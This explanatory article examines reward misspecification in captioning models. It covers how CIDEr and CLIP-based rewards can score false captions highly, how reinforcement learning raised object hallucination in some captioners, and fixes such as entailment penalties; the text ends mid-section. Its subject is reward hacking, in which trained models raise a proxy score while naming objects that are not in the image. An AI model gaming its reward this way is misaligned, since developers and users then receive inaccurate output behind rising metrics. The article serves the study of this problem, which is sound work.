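# Reward misspecification in image captioning: when the reward rises and the caption names the wrong object

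## How a captioner is trained on a similarity score

An image captioner is a model that describes images in words. It takes in a photograph or a video and writes a sentence, or in recent systems a long paragraph, one word at a time. Image search relies on these descriptions, and so do people who train image generators, who need very large numbers of pictures paired with text.

Developers usually train a captioner in two stages. The captioner first learns to predict the words that people wrote about the training images. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it writes its own captions, a program gives each one a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring captions more likely. In much of the research, the reward measures how similar the caption is either to captions that people wrote for the same image (reference captions) or to the image itself.

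Developers want captions that are true of the picture and informative, and they use similarity as a proxy for this. A sentence can be very similar to a good caption and still name the wrong animal. Reward misspecification is this kind of mismatch between what a reward scores highly and what its developers want. Reward hacking is training that exploits the mismatch, so that the reward rises without the intended improvement. Both are fairly easy to observe in captioning, because anyone can compare the caption with the picture. The clearest symptom is object hallucination, where the caption names an object that is not in the image. Some captioners hallucinate objects more often after training on a similarity score.

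### Predicting the next word, then raising a score

Cross-entropy training works one word at a time. Take a photograph whose reference caption is "a cat is sitting on a bed". The captioner receives the photograph and the first word, "a", and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss for that step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to "cat", the word that the person wrote. A probability of 0.6 costs 0.51; a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11. Over the whole caption the loss is

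L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | image, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. A wrong word earns nothing under this rule. If no reference caption for the photograph contains "dog", nothing in that photograph's loss pushes "dog" up.

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, identified two problems with using only cross-entropy training. First, the model continues from a person's words during training but from its own words in use, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the caption. Second, cross-entropy training does not directly raise the scores researchers used to compare captioners, such as CIDEr, which counts the overlap of words and phrases with the reference captions. A developer cannot simply differentiate these scores, because they depend on counts of whole words.

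Reinforcement learning gets round the second difficulty because it needs only the score's value. In the self-critical version, the model writes two captions for each image. One is a random sample, drawing each next word according to the model's probabilities. The other is the default caption, which takes the most probable word at every step and is the caption that a user would get. A program computes the reward r of both, and the parameters θ move in the direction

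[r(sampled) − r(default)] × ∇θ log p(sampled)

The gradient on the right points towards parameters that make the sampled caption more probable. The bracket sets the size and sign of the step, so a sample that scores above the default becomes more likely and one that scores below it becomes less likely. The same bracket applies to every word in the sample, so if a caption scores well because of its last five words, its second word gets the same weight as those five.

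Subtracting the default's reward mostly steadies the training. Rennie and colleagues show that a baseline that does not depend on the sampled caption reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction.

On MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five reference captions each, the method raised the CIDEr of one of the paper's simpler models from 90.9 after cross-entropy training to 106.3. A combination of four stronger models raised the best result on the public leaderboard from 104.9 to 114.7. In the same paper, using METEOR as the reward raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered CIDEr from 90.9 to 80.5, even though both scores measure roughly the same thing, how close a caption is to the reference captions.

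*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for training language models on mathematics. In captioning, GRPO drops the default caption and samples several captions of the same image instead. It replaces the bracket with each caption's reward minus the group's average. In captioning work, this difference is then divided by the group's standard deviation.

Liang (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, compared self-critical training and GRPO from the same starting model, using CIDEr and SPICE. SPICE is closer to a measure of content because it compares the objects, attributes and relations in the captions. After cross-entropy training, CIDEr was 84.3 and SPICE was 16.4. Self-critical training raised CIDEr to 97.6 but left SPICE at 16.4, while GRPO reached 100.0 on CIDEr and 17.1 on SPICE.

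This recipe is still in use, with variations. The video captioner in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was trained first on 78,144 captions by Gemini 3.0 Pro and then with GRPO. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) skips the first stage and starts GRPO from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a general vision-language model that already follows instructions. Both add a penalty that grows as the captioner's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model. Their rewards are newer, with another model checking a caption's claims or working through a list of items, but training uses the reward in the same way.

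### Similarity to references, similarity to the image

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, built their score from n-grams, which are runs of one to four consecutive words. Each n-gram k in a caption gets a weight:

g(k) = (occurrences of k ÷ all n-grams in the caption) × log(images in the dataset ÷ images whose references contain k)

The logarithm gives rare phrases more weight. A word that turns up in the references of every image gets log 1, which is zero. The weights of a caption form a vector, and the score for n-grams of length n is the average cosine between the candidate caption c and the m reference captions s₁ … sₘ:

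CIDErₙ(c) = (1/m) Σⱼ [g(c) · g(sⱼ)] ÷ [‖g(c)‖ ‖g(sⱼ)‖]

The cosine is 1 when the n-gram weights of two captions are in the same proportions and 0 when the captions share no n-gram with a nonzero weight. The full score averages the cosines for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

CIDEr's formula does not use the image, and neither did the experiment that showed CIDEr to be a good score. Vedantam and colleagues gave people three sentences and asked which of two was more similar to the third, without telling them that the sentences described pictures. With 48 reference captions, CIDEr matched the majority's choice on 84% of pairs. This is good evidence that CIDEr measures how closely a caption resembles what people typically write, as it was designed to do. It measures truth only indirectly, to the extent that the references are true and the caption resembles them in the parts that determine whether it is accurate.

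Vedantam and colleagues warned that optimising for a metric could produce sentences that score high but that a human would judge poor. They proposed CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr meant to prevent this, which Rennie and colleagues later optimised. It keeps the word endings that CIDEr strips off, penalises captions whose length differs from the reference, and gives no extra credit when a caption repeats a phrase more often than the reference does. None of these changes adds a penalty for a wrong noun in a caption of ordinary length.

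CLIPScore does without references. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, took CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image and caption pairs from the web. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector of 512 numbers and another that does the same for a text; its training raised the cosine between vectors that belong together and lowered it for mismatched pairs. For a caption vector c and an image vector v,

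CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor 2.5 only rescales the score. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine and generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over the range from 0 to 1. For example, a cosine of 0.30 becomes 0.75. In self-critical training the factor makes each step 2.5 times as large, and in GRPO it cancels when the program divides by the standard deviation.

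CLIPScore agreed with expert ratings of captions better than CIDEr did on a standard set of photographs, with a rank correlation of 51.2 against 43.9 (100 is perfect agreement). It takes the image into account, but it reduces the whole image to one vector and the whole sentence to another, and how far a single noun moves the sentence's vector depends on what CLIP learned. CLIPScore usually, but not always, ranks a correct caption above a copy with one wrong noun. Researchers still use CLIP similarity as a reward with GRPO, and *Re³Cap* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls captioners trained this way highly susceptible to reward hacking.

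### A constructed example: the cat and the dog

CIDEr is simple enough to calculate by hand, so a small example can show how a similarity reward can favour a false caption. The example below and its weights are invented, because nobody appears to have published a training run in which a captioner switched from "cat" to "dog" in exactly this way.

A photograph shows a cat on a bed, and its only reference caption is "a cat is sitting on a bed". The captioner might write a false caption, "a dog is sitting on a bed", or a true one, "a cat resting indoors". To keep the sums short, this example counts only single words. "A" weighs 0, "is" and "on" 0.5 each, "sitting" 1.5, "bed" 2.5, "cat" and "dog" 3 each, and "resting" and "indoors", which are rarer, 5 each. The reference vector then has length √18, or about 4.24. Dividing each vector by the number of words in its caption would not change the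 similarity score, because the cosine cancels the division.

| Caption | True of the photograph? | Overlap with the reference | Length of its vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog is sitting on a bed | no | 9 | 4.24 | 0.50 |
| a cat resting indoors | yes | 9 | 7.68 | 0.28 |
| a cat is sitting on a bed | yes | 18 | 4.24 | 1.00 |

The overlap is the sum of the squared weights of the shared words. For the false caption, that is 0.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 6.25 = 9, from "is", "sitting", "on" and "bed". For "a cat resting indoors", it is also 9, all from "cat". The false caption's 0.50 and the true caption's 0.28 therefore differ only because of the words that the reference lacks. The false caption has one such word, "dog", with a weight of 3. The true caption has two, "resting" and "indoors", each with a weight of 5. CIDEr has no way to account for "resting" being right and "dog" being wrong.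 Both are absent from the reference, and the rarer word lowers the score more.

If the captioner's default is the true caption and the random draw produces the dog caption, the bracket in the self-critical update is 0.50 − 0.28 = 0.22. This is positive, so the update makes the dog caption more likely.

Suppose that after "a" the captioner gives the correct word, "cat", a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.1. In the update that Rennie and colleagues derive, the raw score for the sampled word, "dog", rises in proportion to 0.22 × (1 − 0.1), or about 0.20, and the raw score for "cat" falls in proportion to 0.22 × 0.6, or about 0.13. This training step makes the captioner more likely to name the wrong animal, because "dog" appeared in the same caption as "sitting on a bed".

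The exact correct caption, in the third row of the table, scores 1.00, twice as much as the dog caption, so the update strongly favours it if the captioner samples it. The fault therefore appears only when the captioner does not sample that caption. In GRPO, a group of two dog captions and two copies of "a cat resting indoors" has an average reward of 0.39, so training favours the dog caption. Adding one copy of the exact caption raises the average to 0.51, which puts the dog caption just below it. Training still pushes "a cat resting indoors" down hardest, even though it is true.

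If a captioner has a 1% chance of producing the good sentence on each draw, a group of five draws, the size used by Liang and by Jia and colleagues, will miss it 95% of the time. Jia and colleagues, citing earlier work on reasoning models, argue that reinforcement learning only selects among captions the model can already produce. They tested this by drawing many captions per image and keeping the one with the most phrase overlap with the reference. A captioner trained with reinforcement learning did well on a single draw, but fell behind the model it had started from as the number of draws grew. This suggests that training had narrowed the range of captions it produced. Training may well make a correct caption less likely if it was already rare at the start.

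If the invented weights for "resting" and "indoors" were each below about 2.1, the true caption would score higher than the dog caption. A second reference that mentioned resting would also help it, and real MSCOCO images have five references. Other features of the real score favor the dog caption. "A cat resting indoors" shares no three-word or four-word phrases with the reference, while the dog caption shares several, including "is sitting on", "sitting on a" and "on a bed". CIDEr-D's length penalty would also multiply the true caption's score by about 0.88, because it has four words to the reference's seven, and leave the dog caption's score unchanged.

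A common way to test a scorer is to swap one noun in a caption and compare the scores. CIDEr passes this test, giving the correct caption "a cat is sitting on a bed" 1.00 and "a dog is sitting on a bed" 0.50. The test would not expose this fault, which appears when the correct caption uses different words from the reference.

### Faulty reward, exploited fault, misread image

When a captioner writes "dog" under a picture of a cat, the reward may be flawed, training may have exploited that flaw, or the captioner may have failed to recognize the cat. These problems need different remedies, and people easily confuse them.

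In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the preference order of the developer's real objective. By that definition, the reward here is misspecified even before training, because the dog caption scores 0.50 and the true caption scores 0.28. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) distinguish rewards that weigh the right considerations wrongly, rewards that measure them over too narrow a domain, and rewards that measure a different quantity from the intended one. Using CIDEr to test truth looks like the last kind, because CIDEr measures word overlap rather than accuracy.

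Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the strictest definition. A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if one way of behaving earns a higher average proxy reward than another but a lower average true reward. A captioner that always writes the dog caption and one that always writes "a cat resting indoors" fit this definition. Skalse and colleagues also proved that if every possible randomised behaviour is allowed, two reward functions can avoid being hackable only when one of them is constant. Practically every usable reward is therefore faulty in this sense, so knowing that a reward is hackable does little to predict what training on it will do.

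Whether agents exploit a misspecified reward is a separate, empirical question. Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified rewards for simulated tasks such as traffic control and blood glucose management. In five of the nine, the true reward dropped as agents became more capable. Most of the proxy rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, but this offered little protection. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had warned that such a correlation can break down when training strongly optimises the proxy.

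Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, showed that a few mislabelled examples can spoil a learned reward. They trained a text generator to complete Sudoku grids and used a learned classifier of valid grids as the reward. Of the million examples used to train the classifier, 500 were invalid grids labelled "valid", and all of those ended in 7. The classifier was still 99.3% accurate on held-out data. After reinforcement learning, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7. The reward was above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the grids were valid, compared with 74.7% for a generator trained only to imitate valid grids. Figures such as CIDEr's 84% agreement with people call for similar caution, because they apply to the captions that the researchers collected, and reinforcement learning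 can lead a captioner to produce different ones.

Changing the algorithm does not fix the reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, blame the specification and note that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses. Pang and colleagues likewise treat the choice of algorithm as a separate issue. On this view, moving from self-critical training to GRPO changes the cat and dog problem only in that a larger group is more likely to contain the right sentence. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, distinguish models that game a training signal from models that break the limits of their environment. A captioner can only write words, so its failures are of the first kind.

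An early case of reward exploitation in captioning came from how Rennie and colleagues computed CIDEr-D. They did not at first count the end of the sentence as a word, and fragments such as "with a" and "and a" dominated the gains in score, despite the penalties designed to prevent gaming. Counting the end marker as a word made unfinished sentences score much lower and fixed the problem without any change to the algorithm.

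The same paper contains an error that looks much more like the constructed example but has a different cause. The photograph, from a set of objects in unusual places, shows a person holding a giraffe. One group of models, which compressed each image into a single vector, already had the animal wrong before reinforcement learning. Their caption was "a close up of a person holding a small bird", and afterwards their top caption was "a person is holding a cat in a hand". Another group, which could weigh different regions of the picture, trained on the same reward and went from "a person is holding a small animal in their hand" to "a person holding a giraffe in a field", which names the right animal, though the field is doubtful. The models that wrote "cat" most likely could not recognize the giraffe at either stage. They did become more confident, as the typical probability per word in the top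 caption rose from about 0.45 to 0.74.

In the constructed example, the captioner already wrote "cat" by default, so poor image recognition cannot explain a later "dog". With a real captioner, a developer would want to check what it wrote before reinforcement learning, and then score the false caption and a few true ones with the reward. If the false caption scores higher than a true one that the captioner could write, the reward is faulty for that image. If every true caption scores higher than the false one and the captioner still writes "dog", the developer should check its sampling or its image recognition.

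## Video captioners rewarded for word overlap

The invented dog caption has real counterparts in video captioning. In *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2017) trained a captioner to raise CIDEr and found that some captions it sampled during training scored very well but were false.

They used two collections of short clips: MSR-VTT, which has 10,000 clips with 20 reference captions each, and YouTube2Text, which has 1,970 clips with about 40 each. After cross-entropy training, the captioner trained on a mixture of two losses,

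L = (1 − γ) × cross-entropy loss + γ × reinforcement learning loss

with γ at 0.9995 for the CIDEr reward on MSR-VTT. Pasunuru and Bansal kept the cross-entropy term because they worried that training on a score alone would make captions less readable and might raise the score without improving them. Instead of the default caption's reward, they subtracted a learned prediction of the reward.

### False captions with high scores

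These are the six examples in the paper, with their original grammar. The last column is a second model's estimate of the probability that the reference implies the caption.

| Sampled caption | Reference caption | CIDEr | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| a panda is eating some fried | a panda is eating some bamboo | 256.8 | 0.14 |
| a man and a whale are swimming in a pool | a man and a woman is swimming in the pool | 192.5 | 0.02 |
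| puppies is melting butter on the pan | a man is spreading some butter in a pan | 140.5 | 0.07 |
| a dog is jumping in cucumbers | the dog is jumping in the snow | 126.2 | 0.03 |
| a monkey pulls a woman | a monkey pulls a dogs tail | 116.4 | 0.04 |
| a man is cutting meat into potato | a man is cutting the meat | 114.3 | 0.08 |

The scores can exceed 100 because the CIDEr-D variant of Vedantam and colleagues multiplies the average similarity by 10, and papers often multiply the result by another 100. The whale caption's score of 192.5 therefore corresponds to an average similarity of only about 0.19. That is still high, because CIDEr averages over captions from 20 or 40 people, who describe the same clip in many different ways. After cross-entropy training, the captioner averaged 44.6 on MSR-VTT and 83.9 on YouTube2Text. All six captions in the table score above both averages.

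One wrong noun lowers the reward only a little because most of the caption's phrases still match the reference. The panda caption matches its reference until the last word, so it shares five of six words, four of five two-word phrases, three of four three-word phrases and two of three four-word phrases. A wrong noun in the middle of a sentence breaks more phrases. "Whale," the fifth of ten words, breaks two of the caption's nine two-word phrases, three of the eight three-word phrases and four of the seven four-word phrases. English captions often end with an object or a place, where an error breaks the fewest phrases. The wrong word comes last in four of the six examples.

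Pasunuru and Bansal picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the table shows that false captions can score well but not how often they do.

### Subtracting a penalty when the reference does not imply the caption

Their fix uses a textual entailment model, which takes two sentences and estimates the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They chose a "decomposable attention" model, a neural network that pairs each word of one sentence with similar words in the other, compares the pairs and combines the results. It was trained on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs built from image captions.

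For each sampled caption, the program first computes CIDEr as usual. The entailment model then takes each reference in turn and estimates the probability that this reference implies the caption. The program keeps the highest of these probabilities, Ent, and calculates the corrected reward, which Pasunuru and Bansal call CIDEnt:

CIDEnt = CIDEr − λ if Ent < 0.33

CIDEnt = CIDEr otherwise

With three possible answers, a probability below about a third means the model favours "contradicts" or "neither". The penalty λ is 45 points on MSR-VTT and 75 on YouTube2Text, roughly the captioner's average CIDEr before reinforcement learning. The penalty is subtracted from the reward instead of replacing it with a constant, so a penalised caption can still get a higher reward by matching the references better.

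The test checks whether the caption follows from the reference, so it penalizes objects that the captioner adds or substitutes for the right ones. If the reference describes a man and a woman swimming in a pool, "A man is swimming" follows from it, and leaving out the woman only lowers the CIDEr score. A caption that adds a whale does not follow from the reference, so it triggers the penalty.

The penalty is small compared with the scores in the table. After a 45-point penalty, the whale caption still scores 147.5, and all six captions stay above the MSR-VTT average. After a 75-point penalty, the whale and panda captions stay above the YouTube2Text average and the other four drop below it. Training discourages a false caption only if its reward is lower than the reward predicted for that clip. If the prediction were 100, the whale caption's reward would exceed it by 47.5 points instead of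 92.5, so training would still make the caption more likely, but by a smaller step.

Even so, the corrected reward had a clear effect on MSR-VTT:

| Training | CIDEr | CIDEnt | Captions penalised (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 44.6 | 34.4 | about 23% |
| CIDEr reward | 51.0 | 37.4 | about 30% |
| CIDEnt reward | 51.7 | 44.0 | about 17% |

The last column follows from the other two. Each penalised caption loses 45 points, so an average loss of 10.2 points means about 23% of captions were penalised. On YouTube2Text the same calculation gives about 21%, 27% and 23%.

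Training on CIDEr thus raised both CIDEr and the share of captions that failed the entailment test. This is better evidence of reward hacking than the six examples, because it covers the whole test set and compares the captioner before and after that training. It is still indirect, since the entailment model can also reject true captions. The corrected reward reversed the rise in failures on MSR-VTT and most of it on YouTube2Text. CIDEr changed little, rising by 0.7 on MSR-VTT and falling by 0.8 on YouTube2Text.

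### People preferred the captions trained on CIDEr

Pasunuru and Bansal also had people compare pairs of captions for 250 MSR-VTT clips without knowing which captioner had produced each caption. For each pair, the evaluator judged which caption was more relevant to the video and which was more coherent, or called them equal.

| Captioners compared | Quality | First preferred | Second preferred | No difference |
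|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, CIDEr reward | relevance | 13.6% | 21.6% | 64.8% |
| Cross-entropy, CIDEr reward | coherence | 4.0% | 3.2% | 92.8% |
| CIDEr reward, CIDEnt reward | relevance | 11.6% | 18.4% | 70.0% |
| CIDEr reward, CIDEnt reward | coherence | 2.8% | 2.8% | 94.6% |

A reward with visible faults still improved the captions on average. People judged the CIDEr-trained captioner's captions more relevant for 54 clips and less relevant for 34 (p < 0.02). The corrected reward improved relevance further by a similar margin, 46 clips to 29 (p < 0.03). On YouTube2Text, people again preferred the corrected reward to plain CIDEr, by 13.6% to 8.4%.

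One of the paper's examples suggests how a caption can become more relevant while still naming an object that isn't in the video. For a clip of a band performing a song, the captioner wrote "A person is playing a video game" after cross-entropy training and "A band is playing a video game" after training on CIDEr. The second caption is better because it names the band, but there is no video game in the clip. CIDEr did not introduce this mistake, which was already there before reinforcement learning. With the corrected reward, the caption was "A band is performing a song".

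A direct count of errors supports a similar conclusion. For *Models See Hallucinations*, Liu and Wan (2023) had three annotators check video captions from a range of captioners, and found factual errors in 57.0% of sentences. An individual caption's CIDEr correlated only weakly with its accuracy (0.12 to 0.18). Averages over whole captioners were sometimes more useful. On cooking videos, five captioners ranked in the same order by CIDEr as by their share of accurate sentences, which ran from 24% to 57%. On videos of everyday activities, however, the captioner with the lowest CIDEr had the second-highest share of accurate sentences. A better captioner often improves on both measures, which may be why training on CIDEr helped overall. But reinforcement learning rewards individual captions, and CIDEr is a poor measure of their accuracy.

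### BLEU and SPICE as rewards

BLEU measures how many of a caption's words and short phrases appear in the references, with a penalty for captions that are too short. When Pasunuru and Bansal used it as the reward on MSR-VTT, BLEU rose, but people rated the captions below those from cross-entropy training alone. Adding the entailment penalty to the reward raised both BLEU and the corrected score, but people still rated the captions lower. Pasunuru and Bansal give no figures for these ratings. BLEU probably did worse than CIDEr because it gives common phrases as much credit as rare ones, so "a man is" scores points on many clips.

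Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, had already tried several rewards on MSCOCO photographs. Their BLEU reward raised BLEU-4, which counts phrases of up to four words, from 29.4 to 34.6, the highest score among their captioners. CIDEr rose only from 94.7 to 96.6, and METEOR fell from 25.1 to 24.9.

In both papers, training on SPICE produced long, repetitive captions. SPICE compares content instead of phrases, which makes it look more promising as a reward, but it largely ignores grammar. For a photograph of a fire truck, Liu and colleagues' captioner began with "a red double decker bus on a city street" and then mentioned a bus three more times. The captioner had already called the truck a bus after cross-entropy training. SPICE training didn't correct that error, and it made the sentence worse.

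Liu and colleagues distinguish two conditions that a good metric should meet. It should give high scores to captions that people consider good, and the captions it scores highly should be ones that people consider good. SPICE meets the first condition but not the second. Comparing a metric with human ratings of existing captions mostly tests the first condition, while reinforcement learning depends heavily on the second.

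Their solution was to add SPICE and CIDEr together. The captioner trained on the sum wrote "a red fire truck is on a city street". On 492 test images, raters found its captions acceptable 4 percentage points more often than those of a captioner trained on a mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE (another word-overlap score), even though the other captioner scored higher on all four.

### What the entailment test misses

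The entailment penalty compares the caption with the references and doesn't use the video. If a caption mentions a red car that is in the clip but in none of the references, the penalty cannot distinguish it from an invented car. A single reference must also imply the whole caption, so a true caption that combines the car from one reference with the street from another may fail against both.

In *DualFact+*, Oguz, Hamidullah and colleagues (2026) split captions of cooking and furniture-making videos into small facts, such as which ingredient or tool someone uses, and asked people to judge the facts against the reference caption and against the video. People judged 45.7% of these facts correct against the reference and 84.3% correct against the video. For facts that tie an action to its object or place, the figures were 21.6% and 60.3%. Much of what looks like an error when compared with a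 reference is therefore something the reference leaves out or describes differently. The problem should be smaller for Pasunuru and Bansal, who had 20 or 40 references per clip and used the best match.

Checking captions against the video does not necessarily solve this. On the cooking videos, the automatic video checker that Oguz and colleagues built accepted more than 93% of the facts in generated captions, so good and bad captions received similar scores. For facts such as ingredients and tools, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.28 with human judgments, compared with 0.43 for their text-based checker and 0.14 for CIDEr.

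The entailment model also makes mistakes. Pasunuru and Bansal report that it is 92% accurate on captions, but Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, found that the same type of model did much worse when two sentences differed by a single word. Their version, also trained on SNLI but without one optional component, fell from 84.7% accuracy on the standard test to 51.9% on theirs. On vegetables, such as tomato and potato, it got 43.1% right. It made more errors when the two words had more similar word vectors. Among contradictory pairs, accuracy fell from 46.2% for the least similar group to 20.2% for the most similar.

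Glockner and colleagues did not include animals as a category, but "cat" and "dog" occur in similar sentences and probably have similar representations. The whale and the cucumbers are much further from the right words, so an entailment model that detects those errors could easily miss a dog in place of a cat. Since the program keeps the highest probability across the references, one wrongly high probability is enough to cancel the penalty.

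McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found a related weakness in the same type of model, trained on a different collection. They tested it on sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. For instance, "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply "The actor paid the judge". The model was almost always wrong, because it ignores word order and tends to answer "implies" when the words match. If a reference describes a dog chasing a cat, a caption describing the cat chasing the dog would probably pass. The entailment model is least reliable on captions that share many words with the reference, which are also the captions CIDEr tends to overrate.

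Developers still compare texts to find invented objects in captions. In *MVRCap* (2026), a language model compares each video caption with a reference text and penalises objects the caption invents. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* instead has a model check each claim against the video itself.

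## Image captioners trained to raise CIDEr

CIDEr became the usual reward for photo captioners after Rennie and colleagues used it to reach the top of the MSCOCO leaderboard. Their four combined captioners also beat the previous leader on BLEU-4 (35.2 against 34.3), ROUGE-L (56.3 against 55.2) and METEOR (27.0 against 26.6), so the gain did not look like the result of exploiting a single metric. When they tried those three scores as rewards, each score was highest after training on that score and second highest after training on CIDEr. Rewarding several scores at once did no better overall than rewarding CIDEr alone.

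The researchers also read the captions. On ordinary MSCOCO photographs, all their captioners seemed about equally good. On photographs of objects in unusual places, CIDEr training seemed to make the better captioners more accurate. For a picture of a boat in an odd setting, one group of captioners produced "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it" before CIDEr training and "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building" after it. The paper does not report how often captions named something that was not there.

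### Counting objects that are not there

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced such a count, called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It covers the 80 kinds of object that MSCOCO's annotators outlined in the photographs. A program splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular and uses a list of synonyms to match words to the 80 classes, so that "player" counts as a person. It treats "hot dog" as one item so that the "dog" in it is not counted as an animal.

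The program then counts each object as present if the annotators outlined it in the image or a reference caption mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because using either alone gave hallucination rates that were too high. People leave objects out of their captions, and caption writers and annotators use words differently. For example, the annotators outlined dining tables, but people also write "table" for a coffee table.

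CHAIR has two versions:

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

One captioner described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the photograph shows no bench. One of the three listed objects in the caption (a person, a cell phone and a bench) is hallucinated, so its CHAIRi is 1/3, and it counts as one hallucinated caption in CHAIRs. Another captioner wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which has no hallucinated objects. On the CIDEr scale used here, the bench caption scored 87 and the accurate one scored 54.

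If a captioner calls a cat a dog, CHAIR counts the dog as hallucinated unless the picture also contains a dog, but it does not penalise the missing cat. It also misses objects outside MSCOCO's 80 classes and wrong breeds, since its synonym list turns both "poodle" and "chihuahua" into "dog". *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to pick out objects of any kind and matched them to reference objects by meaning. It found 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR on a set of human-checked MSCOCO captions, and 30.8% more on nocaps, which has many objects outside those classes. CHAIR rates are therefore better for comparing captioners than for estimating their total errors.

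### Five captioners before and after

Rohrbach and colleagues evaluated five captioners on 5,000 test images, once after cross-entropy training and again after self-critical training on CIDEr. LRCN and FC compress the image into a single vector. Att2In, TopDown and TopDown-BB can give different weights to different regions of the image, and TopDown-BB gets its regions from an object detector.

| Captioner | CIDEr | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) |
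|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7 → 17.7 | 12.6 → 12.9 |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4 → 14.4 | 11.0 → 10.1 |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8 → 12.2 | 7.9 → 8.4 |
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4 → 13.6 | 6.1 → 8.8 |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3 → 10.4 | 5.9 → 6.9 |

TopDown is the clearest case. Its CIDEr rose by almost 10 points, while the number of captions with a hallucinated object rose from about 420 to about 680. The other standard scores did not reveal the problem, since METEOR rose from 26.7 to 27.0 and SPICE from 19.9 to 20.4. TopDown's CHAIRi also rose, which means a larger share of the objects it named were wrong, so naming more objects per caption cannot fully explain the rise in CHAIRs.

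Among the other models, TopDown-BB and Att2In also got worse, LRCN's share of hallucinated captions did not change, and FC improved. FC's one-point improvement on 5,000 captions could be chance, so it is weak evidence that CIDEr training helped. TopDown's five-point rise is far too large to be chance. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr does not penalise hallucination enough, so the score and hallucination can rise together.

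Some of the increase may depend on how a captioner searches for its final caption. These figures come from beam search, which here keeps the five most probable partial captions at each step instead of one. Beam search reduced hallucination in every captioner trained with cross-entropy, but not always after CIDEr training. When the CIDEr-trained Att2In kept only one partial caption, its rate fell from 12.2% to 10.8%, the same rate it had with beam search before CIDEr training. CIDEr training may therefore not have made Att2In hallucinate more when it keeps only one partial caption.

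One captioner in the study had a different second stage, in which it learned to write captions that another network could not distinguish from human ones. Its share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 10.7% to 8.2%, but its CIDEr also fell, from 100.4 to 79.3, so anyone choosing by CIDEr would have rejected the version that hallucinated less. Earlier human evaluations had found the captions from the two stages comparable in quality.

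### False cats with high scores

To see how the scores treat individual errors, Rohrbach and colleagues made a restricted version of TopDown. Whenever this version was about to name one of the 80 objects that was not in the image, the program made that word almost impossible to choose, so the captioner had to use another. Both versions wrote the same words up to that point.

| Image | Caption | Hallucinated object | CIDEr | METEOR | SPICE |
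|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cat is sitting on a bed in a room | cat | 69.7 | 23.8 | 12.1 |
| 1 | A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it | none | 52.5 | 25.4 | 23.5 |
| 2 | A cat laying on the ground with a frisbee | cat | 37.0 | 13.1 | 8.0 |
| 2 | A black and white animal laying on the ground | none | 17.4 | 15.9 | 7.7 |

The false caption for the first image adds a cat that isn't there, and the one for the second calls another animal a cat. CIDEr scores the false caption higher for both images. METEOR scores the truer caption higher for both, and SPICE does so only for the first. The false caption for the second image does correctly mention the frisbee.

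The second pair closely resembles the constructed example of the cat and the dog. The truer caption uses the vague word "animal" and scores less than half as much as the caption that names the wrong species. Self-critical training would therefore favour the wrong name if the "animal" caption were the default. However, TopDown had been trained only with cross-entropy when it generated the two captions that falsely mention a cat, so they illustrate a fault in CIDEr and not the effect of rewarding it.

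Across whole sets of captions, CIDEr correlated only weakly with the absence of a hallucinated object, with correlations of 0.26 for FC, 0.23 for Att2In and 0.19 for TopDown. SPICE's correlations were somewhat higher, at 0.32, 0.28 and 0.22.

### What people thought of the captions

For 500 of the test images, Rohrbach and colleagues had crowdworkers rate captions from five captioners, including TopDown before and after CIDEr training. Three people scored each caption from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). For each image, the researchers calculated the correlation between an automatic score and the average ratings of the five captions, then averaged these correlations over all the images.

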